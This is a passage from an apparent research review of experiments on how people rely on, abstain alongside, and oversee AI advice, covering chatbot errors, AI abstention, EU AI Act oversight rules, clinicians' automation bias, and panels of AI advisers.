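With these incentives, answering earns money on average only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Participants with AI advice answered over 90% of the questions, but only about one in six of their answers was right. Under the payment rule, they lost an average of 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 to 7 cents for participants without AI.

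Incentives made people rely on the AI less. In Study 2, participants asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions with incentives and 5.4 without them. In Study 3, they asked on 4.5 and 5.3. Incentives also led them to get more questions right in both studies. In Study 4, where participants couldn't avoid seeing the advice, incentives doubled the share of right answers from 7% to 14%, so some people must have rejected advice they would otherwise have accepted.

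Before collecting the data for these three studies, Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that incentives would make people decline more often, but less so when AI advice was available. Incentives raised the share of declined questions by 4, 9 and 5 percentage points without AI advice, and by 0, 6 and 6 points with it. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant in any of the studies, so the results did not support the prediction that AI advice would weaken the effect of incentives.

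Incentives had a proportionally larger effect on people with AI advice. In Study 4, they made declining about six times as common among people with the advice (from 1.2% to 7.1%), but only 1.1 times as common among people without it. People who received advice therefore cared about the consequences of being wrong, although they still declined far less often than people without AI.

### Whether it was reasonable to follow the AI

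Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the AI was usually wrong. In their view, people who see a fluent answer need less evidence to decide they know enough to respond. But nobody told the participants that the AI was bad at these questions. If Fok and Weld are right that we should judge reliance by what a person could expect beforehand, the AI's errors don't determine whether following it was sensible.

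The accuracy of other chatbots gives some idea of what participants could have expected. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues asked three newer models the same six questions. By the researchers' own marking list, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave five acceptable answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave three, for a total of 13 out of 18 (72%).

A participant who expected the AI to be right 72% of the time, and who would have been right 28% of the time alone, had good reason to copy it. Copying would also have been better than declining, since it would have earned 4.4 cents per question on average. The average confidence of 76 is also close to what such a person should report. The results are therefore roughly what one would see if people treated the AI as an ordinary chatbot and did little to check its answers.

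The scores also suggest that most people without incentives copied nearly every answer. Of the 18 recorded answers, one is clearly correct under the marking list (a green turtle) and a second is arguably correct (a white uniform with blue trim). Someone who copied all 18 would have been right about 6% to 11% of the time, and participants without incentives were right 7% to 11% of the time.

The effect of incentives is the best evidence for Marcoccia and colleagues' interpretation. The recorded advice was equally bad with and without incentives, yet participants who could lose money did better. Some evidently had doubts or memories that they used only when money depended on accuracy. However, the basic payment was only 30 pence, and without incentives a wrong answer cost nothing, so participants had little reason to make the effort.

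Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, provide more evidence that people start out expecting good advice. Their participants answered two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with a chatbot, and could then change their answers. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to trust a helpful chatbot 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, a consistently unhelpful chatbot still persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than a helpful one.

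Reliance in those experiments was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. This supports the view that the film participants were relying on their usual expectations. It also shows that people can keep those expectations through several conversations with an adviser that is always wrong.

An older experiment suggests that it also matters when people can get an answer. In University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know*, about 100 people answered general-knowledge questions with and without internet access. With access, they were about 5% *more* likely to say they didn't know. But they looked up an answer only after saying so, whereas the film participants could get the AI's answer before responding.

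People in Studies 2 and 3 asked the AI for help on about five of the six questions, and asking for help can itself be an admission of ignorance. The figures for declining to answer don't include these requests because they count only final answers. So people may have recognised that they didn't know, asked for help, and then believed what they were told.

A better test of Marcoccia and colleagues' explanation would be to tell participants how accurate the AI is and vary that accuracy. If people declined to answer just as rarely when they knew the AI was inaccurate, the cause would probably be the mere presence of an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If the AI were accurate enough, declining less often would be an improvement.

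### When the AI declines to answer

An AI can also abstain, for example when it is likely to be wrong. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how abstaining affects the way people respond to the advice the AI does give. The 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two equally good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had chosen well.

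The AI gave one group advice on every decision, but showed the other group "No advice available" on two of decisions three to six. The researchers told this second group that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to help, but they chose the two decisions at random. All the advice was sound. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended that participants in both groups take a good option other than the one they had picked. The table shows how often they switched to it.

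| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated financial experts (115 people) | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73% | 68% |

The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, but the fall among the non-experts was not significant by itself. The effects almost exactly cancel when weighted by group size, so a study that looked only at the average would have found no effect. How expert people believed they were predicted how they responded to abstention, but their actual accuracy on the tasks did not.

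The AI's abstentions seem to have kept the self-rated experts receptive to advice, rather than making them more receptive. When their own first choice was poor, experts who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Those whose AI sometimes abstained accepted it 61% of the time before the first abstention and 67% afterwards.

Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people grow tired of weighing each recommendation against their own judgement. Self-rated experts reported less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale), while other people's burden did not change. But the researchers estimate that this reduction raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point difference unexplained.

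Because the advice was always sound, accepting it could not hurt. Self-rated experts also made more good final choices when the AI sometimes abstained, though this result was exploratory. With an AI that is often wrong, the same receptiveness could lead confident people to make more mistakes.

Users may not welcome an AI that abstains. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate an AI's responses to 18 questions. Some responses were right and some were wrong, and most participants also saw two or four refusals. People were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. Refusals without a reason scored 1.2 out of 5. Adding a short reason raised this to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but made no significant difference when there were four.

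Participants also didn't think the AI's other answers were more accurate when it sometimes refused, so users may give an AI little credit for admitting what it doesn't know. Training models to satisfy users could therefore discourage useful refusals.

Neither experiment measured whether an AI's abstention makes people more willing to abstain, but the failed requests in Study 1a suggest it might. Participants with AI declined 6% of questions in that study, compared with 3% in the replication, where every request produced an answer. If people who got no reply declined as often as those without AI, the failures would account for almost all of the difference.

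### Lost abstentions in a group

The film participants answered alone, so applying the result to group decisions is an inference. In theory, a group is often more accurate if its least informed members abstain. If an AI gives those members an answer, they may vote after all, and they will vote the same way if they all use the same AI.

The table compares two groups choosing between two answers. The group of five from earlier has three better-informed members and two weak members who are right 52% of the time. The group of 101 has 61 better-informed members who are right 60% of the time and 40 weak members who are right 52% of the time. The better-informed members ignore the AI, and all errors are independent except those of members who follow the AI.

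| What the weak members do | Group of 5 | Group of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 77% | 94% |
| Vote on their own judgement | 72% | 92% |
| Follow an AI that is right 60% of the time | 71% | 60% |
| Follow an AI that is right 80% of the time | 84% | 80% |
| Follow an AI that is right 95% of the time | 94% | 95% |

In the larger group, 40 people voting on their own weak evidence do little harm, because most of their mistakes cancel out. If they follow the AI instead, its answer starts with 40 votes and needs only 11 of the other 61 to win. The AI then has to be right more than 94% of the time for the group to do better than if those 40 had abstained. In the group of five, the AI has to be right only 69% of the time.

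These figures may understate the damage a poor AI could do, because the film experiments suggest that better-informed people would follow it too. But people might abstain more readily in a group, where somebody else may know the answer. Most uninformed students in the Princeton experiment with the coloured balls did abstain.

The film results also show how AI advice could change a vote among more than two answers. Suppose a large group adopts its most popular answer, and its members behave like participants in Study 4 without incentives. Without AI, 27% would vote for the right answer, 38% would vote for various wrong ones, and 35% would abstain. The right answer would win unless more than 27% of the members chose the same wrong one. With AI, only 7% would vote for the right answer and 92% for wrong ones. Even if those wrong votes were spread evenly over three recorded answers, each would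 get about 30% of the vote and beat the right answer.

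## Can people tell when an AI is wrong well enough to oversee it?

An AI's mistakes would do less harm if a person checked its answers and rejected the wrong ones. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an overseer can either accept the AI's answer or override it by choosing the other one. Overriding a wrong answer makes it right, and overriding a right answer makes it wrong. If the AI is right with probability a, and the overseer overrides a share h of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones, then

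accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h − a × f.

The overseer adds accuracy only if h/f is greater than a/(1 − a). Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones will override both at the same rate, which lowers accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time. The next table is for an overseer with some skill, who catches half of the AI's wrong answers and rejects a tenth of its right ones.

| AI's accuracy alone | Accuracy with this overseer | h/f needed to add accuracy | This overseer's h/f |
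|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | 1.5 | 5 |
| 75% | 80% | 3 | 5 |
| 90% | 86% | 9 | 5 |
| 99% | 90% | 99 | 5 |

The same person improves on the AI's answers when the AI is less than 83% accurate, and makes them worse when it is more accurate than that. The job is harder when there are more than two possible answers, because the overseer has to find the right one as well as notice that the AI is wrong.

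An overseer can be worth having even if it lowers accuracy, because some mistakes do more harm than others. With the AI that is right 90% of the time, this overseer catches five errors and rejects nine right answers in every 100 answers. That reduces total harm if an uncaught error does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring and border control. Under Article 14, providers must supply each system in a form that lets its overseers understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware that people may follow the system automatically or too readily, which the Act calls automation bias.

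None of this applies yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems whose uses the Act lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

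Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no standard for how many errors an overseer must catch. It requires that people be able to override the AI and know about automation bias, but someone can meet both conditions and still be unable to tell which answers are wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

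The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each person would confirm 30% of false matches. Both would confirm only 9% if their errors were independent, but 30% if the same resemblances always misled them both.

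### Learning an AI's accuracy without the answers

An overseer who knew how accurate the AI was would at least know how readily to override it. But in many jobs people learn the right answer much later or never, so the overseer can see only how often the AI agrees with them.

People can learn very little about an AI's accuracy from how often they agree with it unless they are good at the task. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time on questions with two answers, and an AI with independent errors is right with probability a. They agree when both are right (probability 0.6a) or both are wrong (probability 0.4(1 − a)), for a total of 0.4 + 0.2a. The person therefore agrees with an AI that is 70% accurate in 54% of cases, and with one that is 90% accurate in 58%.

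A person would need roughly 600 cases for this difference of four percentage points to be twice the standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves the observed rate. Even then, if they chose whichever of the two accuracies fitted better, they would be wrong about one time in six. They would need about 1,700 cases to reduce that to one in twenty. The next table applies the two-standard-error test to people of different ability.

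| Person's own accuracy | Agreement with an AI that is right 70% of the time | Agreement with an AI that is right 90% of the time | Cases needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| 60% | 54% | 58% | 620 |
| 70% | 58% | 66% | 150 |
| 90% | 66% | 82% | 35 |
| 100%, or sees the right answers | 70% | 90% | 20 |

So the people who most need a good adviser are the slowest to recognise one. Checking some of the AI's answers against the truth may help, since 20 such checks are about as informative as watching it for 600 cases (bottom row).

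The calculation makes oversight look easier than it is, because it assumes that overseers know their own accuracy and that their errors are independent of the AI's. A person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time would agree in 58% of cases, but so would a person and an AI that are each right 70% of the time. Overseers who don't know their own accuracy therefore can't work out the AI's from how often they agree with it. If a person at 60% and an AI at 70% tend to make the same mistakes, they could agree in up to 90% of cases, and the AI would look far more accurate than it is. This may be one reason why participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments trusted a consistently wrong chatbot as much as a helpful one when they received no feedback.

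### Learning from feedback

People learn more about an AI's reliability when they see the right answers, but they learn slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 American adults used the same simulated AI for three tasks. It was right 30% of the time at judging whether sentences were grammatical, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and the order of the tasks varied. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the right one, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

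Before each task, participants also said what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out right, and if it turned out wrong. The researchers used these responses to work out how firmly each person held their first estimate, and so how far Bayes' rule would move it after each round. Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule would.

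For example, suppose someone initially believes the AI is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it get seven answers right and three wrong. The AI then gets three out of ten right in the grammar task. By Bayes' rule, their estimate should fall to 10/20, or 50%, but if they update only half as much as they should, it falls only to 60%. If they are right 55% of the time themselves, they will still prefer the AI's answers when they should prefer their own.

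The estimate of one half is uncertain because its benchmark comes from people's answers to hypothetical questions, and any noise in those answers would make people seem slower to learn than they were. But the estimate stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 when the researchers changed which answers they counted as usable.

Participants also carried their opinions of the AI from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate at the end of one task was ten percentage points higher began the next task three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a mistake, because a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict. Participants were using one system, and someone who believes that a system good at one task tends to be good at others has reason to carry over part of what they learned. Doing so can still mislead them badly, as it would if they moved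 from the picture questions to the grammar task.

Participants let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in themselves. Those who said at the outset that they generally trusted automation started with higher estimates of the AI's accuracy, as did those who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly.

### Choosing among AI systems of unknown quality

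An overseer may also have to decide which AI to use, if any. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, simulated a market in which buyers can't see the quality of what they buy. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin mark was cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The ten systems were new in every round, so participants could learn how common bad systems were, but not which ones to avoid.

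Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw a label giving each system's accuracy in tests. This was low for two thirds of the bad systems but high for the other third, to represent systems that do well in tests but fail in practice. The researchers expected participants to be right about 55% of the time on their own. In the table below, the first two columns of figures follow from the study's design, and the last shows what participants did, averaged over those with and without labels.

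| Bad systems out of ten | Accuracy of a system picked at random | Accuracy of a system with a high label | Decisions handed to an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

People should nearly always have delegated when bad systems were rare, and those without full information should never have delegated when nine out of ten systems were bad. People adjusted in the right direction but much too little, even though they saw after every decision whether it had been right. They also overestimated how common bad systems were in the first market and underestimated it in the other two.

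The labels hardly changed how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. Participants with labels got about 1.2 more decisions in ten right when three systems were bad and 0.8 more when six were, but the labels made no clear difference when nine were bad.

In the market where nine systems were bad, another 30 participants learned which systems were good. They almost always picked the good one when they delegated, but they delegated only 58% of their decisions. By deciding the rest themselves, they got about five fewer answers right out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as reasons. Participants may also have held back because they never saw an AI's answer before handing over a decision, so they had no fluent explanation to persuade them, unlike the people who consulted chatbots about puzzles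 and films.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

Telling people how accurate an AI is works best when it corrects an inflated expectation. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. The 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. Depending on the group, the AI was right about one, two or three of the five, and half the groups were told how many it got right before making their final choice.

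| AI's accuracy | Final accuracy compared with people's own first guesses, accuracy hidden | Final accuracy compared with people's own first guesses, accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Significantly lower | No drop |
| 40% | Slightly lower, but not significantly | No improvement |
| 60% | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

People overestimated the accuracy of the two weaker versions of the AI, so they switched to those versions' guesses too often until they learned the actual accuracy. The best version was about as accurate as people expected, and disclosing its accuracy made little difference.

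Two features of the design made disclosure unusually useful. First, participants learned how many of those same five guesses were right, whereas a real user would at best have the AI's record on other cases, which might be easier. Second, an AI with 20% accuracy does worse than picking one of three contestants at random, so the best response to the disclosure was to ignore the AI. Bhattacharya and colleagues made the weak AI by choosing mostly transcripts on which GPT-4 had guessed wrong. People also did worse than chance on those transcripts, which suggests that the same lies fooled both people and GPT-4.

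People can use accuracy figures to decide which source to prefer, but not to identify which answers are wrong. Someone who accepts everything an AI says because its record is better than their own may become much more accurate, but they add nothing as an overseer. To oversee the AI, they need to know something about the particular case.

### Showing how the AI reached its answer

Explanations are supposed to give people that knowledge. The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how more detailed advice can make people more accurate without making them better overseers.

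The 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria and had some experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each looked at 16 advertisements, with photographs and technical details, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had decided the right answers. GPT-5.1 assessed every car three times, once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both. One group saw only the overall verdict. The other groups also saw the two separate verdicts, written explanations, or both.

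| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Overrode right advice | 32.2% | 22.6% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Final accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Participants were a little more likely to override wrong advice than right advice. The extra information barely changed that gap and mainly made them override less. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, they had to override wrong advice at more than three times the rate of right advice to improve on its accuracy. They did so at 1.4 times the rate when shown only the overall verdict and 1.6 times when shown everything. Across all four groups, overriding turned 20.8% of the AI's answers from right to wrong and 9.7% from wrong to right, so participants were right about 64% of the time, 11 percentage points less than the AI alone.

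When the two verdicts on a car agreed, seeing them separately led people to follow right advice more often (80% of the time, up from 71%) but to override wrong advice less often (25%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference. Agreement looked like confirmation to people, even though both verdicts came from the same model and the researchers had picked the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or conflicted.

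Participants never learned whether their decisions were correct, so they could not have known that agreement was uninformative. Outside the laboratory, verdicts may well be right more often when they match. The result therefore shows that people treat agreement as evidence without checking it, but not that doing so would usually hurt them.

Other attempts to help have had mixed results. Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, neither showing the AI's uncertainty nor explaining its advice through similar examples or the most important features had a clear effect on appropriate reliance. Studies that gave people a second opinion reported improvements, as did studies of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice. Each of these findings rests on only one to three experiments. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation should help most when it gives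 people something they can check, which a list of the features that influenced a model rarely does.

### Evidence from clinicians

Twenty of those 22 experiments used novices, who may be unable to catch an AI's mistakes because they can't do the task well themselves. Studies of doctors are a better test of what trained overseers can do, and their results vary widely.

The most encouraging study is *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi and co-authors, 2022). Twenty-one endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, diagnosed growths in 504 videos with and without an AI's advice. Correct advice multiplied the odds that a doctor would give the AI's diagnosis by about 3.5, while wrong advice multiplied them by only about 1.9. The doctors could therefore partly tell when the AI was right, and doctors working with the AI did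 better than either alone.

Radiologists did less well in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and co-authors, 2023). Twenty-seven of them graded breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
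|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group, which had only five people, got more than half of the X-rays wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had also given the radiologists good reason to trust the suggestions by starting with ten right ones in a row. The error rate was then 30%, much higher than a hospital would expect from a system it had bought. As in the puzzle experiment, the radiologists' trust may have been reasonable in advance, but the results show that they could not be counted on to catch the errors.

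Doctors can also make too little use of an AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal and co-authors, 2023), radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and the predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and hurt when it was unsure. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same image. This second mistake, a form of correlation neglect, makes an AI's agreement seem more reassuring than it is.

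These studies differ in too many ways to show why the endoscopists did better. One likely reason is that they could judge how hard each growth was to classify, and so knew when to rely on the AI. A radiologist who sees the AI's suggested grade before deciding on one may find it harder to separate their own judgment from the AI's.

### Whether overseers lose their skill

Doctors who can catch an AI's mistakes today may become worse at it if they stop practising without the AI. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and co-authors, 2025), a study of four Polish centres. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during an examination. After that, the examination date determined whether the doctor used the AI, so the same doctors still did some examinations without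 it.

The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the change. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. This fall of six percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

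The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the fall. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried in the second. The patients may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture.

The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. If the AI had weakened only their unaided performance, doctors using it should have found adenomas at least as often as before. The three-point gap is small enough to be chance. If it is real, either something else made detection harder in the second period, or the doctors were already searching less carefully while the AI was on.

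Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and been less alert on days without them. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them examine the same recorded videos unaided.

The study did not measure how well doctors caught the AI's errors, but that ability is closely linked to spotting growths, because a doctor can correct for a growth the AI missed only by seeing it. A loss of skill would also make it harder to notice that an AI was unreliable. By the earlier calculation, an overseer whose accuracy fell from 70% to 60% would need about 620 cases instead of 150 to tell a good AI from a mediocre one.

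## Do several AI advisers, or separate human and AI judgements, give better decisions?

People who judge each case before they see an AI's answer keep practising their skill, and the AI can't sway them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure based on this idea, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without AI advice.

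Suppose each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all errors are independent. The procedure gives the right answer if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h.

If h is 0.7 and a is 0.8, this is 0.560 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826.

The result is the same as a majority vote of two people and the AI. When the first person and the AI agree, they have two of the three votes, so there is no need to ask the second person. The next table uses the same accuracies and assumes that when three people vote, the third is also asked only to break a tie.

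| Method | Accuracy | Human judgements per case |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.700 | 1 |
| Majority of three people | 0.784 | 2.42 |
| AI alone | 0.800 | 0 |
| Confirmation tree | 0.826 | 1.38 |

The logarithmic weights introduced earlier are 1.39 for the AI's judgement here and 0.85 for each person's. Any two of the three judgements together outweigh the third, so a simple majority is the best way to combine them. If the AI is right more than 84.5% of the time, its judgement outweighs two people's combined, and always following it is better than taking a majority.

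The procedure is also fairly safe when nobody knows how accurate the AI is. If each person is right with probability 0.7, the formula simplifies to 0.49 + 0.42a, where a is the AI's accuracy. An AI no better than chance therefore leaves accuracy at 0.70, the same as one person alone. The AI has one vote out of three, so it decides the result only when the two people would disagree.

### Results on ten datasets

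Berger and colleagues compared the procedure with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, containing 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in the bowel, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. Each dataset included judgements made with and without AI advice. To simulate the procedure, they paired people who had judged the same case without advice and added the AI's answer.

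On average, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people with AI advice (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). It was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, although the interval included zero in four of them. The second person had to decide in 20% to 49% of cases.

The gain came from how the two methods settle disagreements between the first person and the AI. The table shows how often each method gave the right answer in those cases.

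| | Person who sees the AI's advice | Second person, without advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong (21% of cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right (13% of cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who saw opposing advice mostly kept their own answer. They adopted the advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling right advice from wrong. Under-reliance therefore reduced their accuracy more than over-reliance did, unlike in the puzzle and film experiments, where people often accepted wrong answers.

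The 34% may be a little too low. In four of the datasets, different people judged with and without advice, so the researchers had to estimate how many had changed their minds. They counted adoption as zero in cases where everyone without advice already agreed with the AI, even though nobody in those cases needed to change their mind to match it.

At these rates, the advised person would be right in about 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements in every 100 cases, and the second person in about 21. Someone who always followed the AI would also be right in 21. By this rough calculation, the procedure corrects people's reluctance to take good advice but does no better than the AI alone.

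In an earlier paper with similar findings, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the procedure on six datasets. The procedure was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but the AI alone was more accurate than the procedure on all six. The case for the procedure is therefore strongest where a person has to approve every decision, since its final answer always matches at least one person's own judgement.

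Correlated errors help to explain why it fell short of the AI. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong. These rates would be equal if people's errors were independent of the AI's, so the gap suggests that people and AI systems find many of the same cases hard.

### Where separate judgements do worse

The procedure was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than people with AI advice when the AI was right, and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. If people kept responding in the same way, the procedure would still be more accurate overall as long as the AI was right more than about 53% of the time, though this figure is extrapolated from averages over very different tasks.

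The procedure also depends on people being able to do the task. In the hotel review dataset, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The second person's judgement was therefore little better than chance, and by the formula the procedure is right only about 70% of the time. Stating the AI's accuracy alongside its advice led people to rely on the advice more, and they did 6 percentage points better than the procedure.

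That was one of 16 conditions in which the AI also gave an explanation or further information. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of them, about equal in two and less accurate in three, all of which used hotel reviews. However, three of the 11 compared it with people who saw the AI's explanation but never its answer, which is a weak test.

The benefit of the procedure depends heavily on the second person's skill. In the five studies in which the same people judged with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted participants into low, middle and high performers. A low performer did 17 percentage points better in the procedure than with AI advice if a high performer broke the ties, but one point worse if another low performer did. The researchers therefore suggest reserving senior doctors for cases where a junior doctor and the AI disagree.

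Part of the gain may come from the second person whom the procedure used in about a third of cases, rather than from keeping the judgements separate. People given AI advice worked alone, so a fairer comparison would give them the same amount of help from a colleague.

All these results come from simulations, and people might behave differently in practice. The first person may make less effort if they know that an AI, and perhaps a colleague, will judge the case too. Someone who knows that a case has already caused disagreement may examine it more closely. The simulations don't capture either effect, because nobody in the datasets was in either position.

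### Why larger panels of AI advisers look more divided

Someone unsure about an AI's answer can ask more AIs instead of another person. By Condorcet's theorem, this makes the majority more reliable if the AIs are independent and better than chance. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that users will also see more disagreement. In the paper, a panel counts as visibly divided if at least two advisers are on each side.

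If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, all 20 are right with probability 0.9²⁰ = 0.12, and exactly one is wrong with probability 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ = 0.27. In almost all the remaining 61% of cases, at least two are right and at least two are wrong. The majority is still right more than 99.999% of the time, so a user who took any disagreement as a warning would doubt most of the panel's answers for no good reason.

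With less accurate advisers, adding more eventually makes disagreement more likely than a correct majority. This first happens with 6 advisers if each is right 60% of the time, 14 at 70% and 32 at 75%. It never happens if each is right at least 80% of the time.

The boundary is at 80% because adding advisers of that accuracy to a large panel makes near-unanimity and wrong majorities rarer at roughly the same rate. Each extra adviser multiplies the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p, the accuracy of one adviser, and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)). Both factors are 0.8 when p = 0.8. With less accurate advisers, near-unanimity becomes rare faster than wrong majorities do.

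The majority of a divided panel can still be right, so passing the boundary is no reason to stop adding advisers. Users should look at the margin of the vote. If all advisers are independent and have the same accuracy p, each vote on one side cancels one on the other, and the odds that the majority is right are (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power of the margin. With 14 advisers at 70% accuracy, the majority is right 94% of the time overall. After an 8–6 vote, the odds are (0.7/0.3)² = 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%, so somewhat less trust is justified.

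### How people respond to several AI advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people use panels of AI advisers. Its 348 participants, recruited online in Japan, each made 50 predictions in one of three tasks: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater wanted to see their partner again. Participants answered, saw the advice with short explanations, and answered again. In the main study, 260 participants each had one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was a simple prediction model that was right on exactly 70% of cases.

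Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time. Final accuracy was significantly higher with three advisers than with one in the income task (an average of 73.7% versus 70.6%) and the dating task (a median of 68% versus 64%). The number of advisers made no significant difference in the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

The advisers were models that all came from one set of 500 training cases, and they probably shared many errors. If they had been independent, a majority of five would have been right 84% of the time, and participants could have gained much more by always following it. Each group also had only 26 to 32 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from having five advisers.

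The next table shows how often participants who disagreed with the advice switched to the majority's answer. The second column is a calculation for independent advisers, not a result of the experiment.

| Advisers for and against | Chance that the majority is right, if independent | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 70% | 54% | 33% | 43% |
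| 2–1 | 70% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3–2 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3–0 | 93% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
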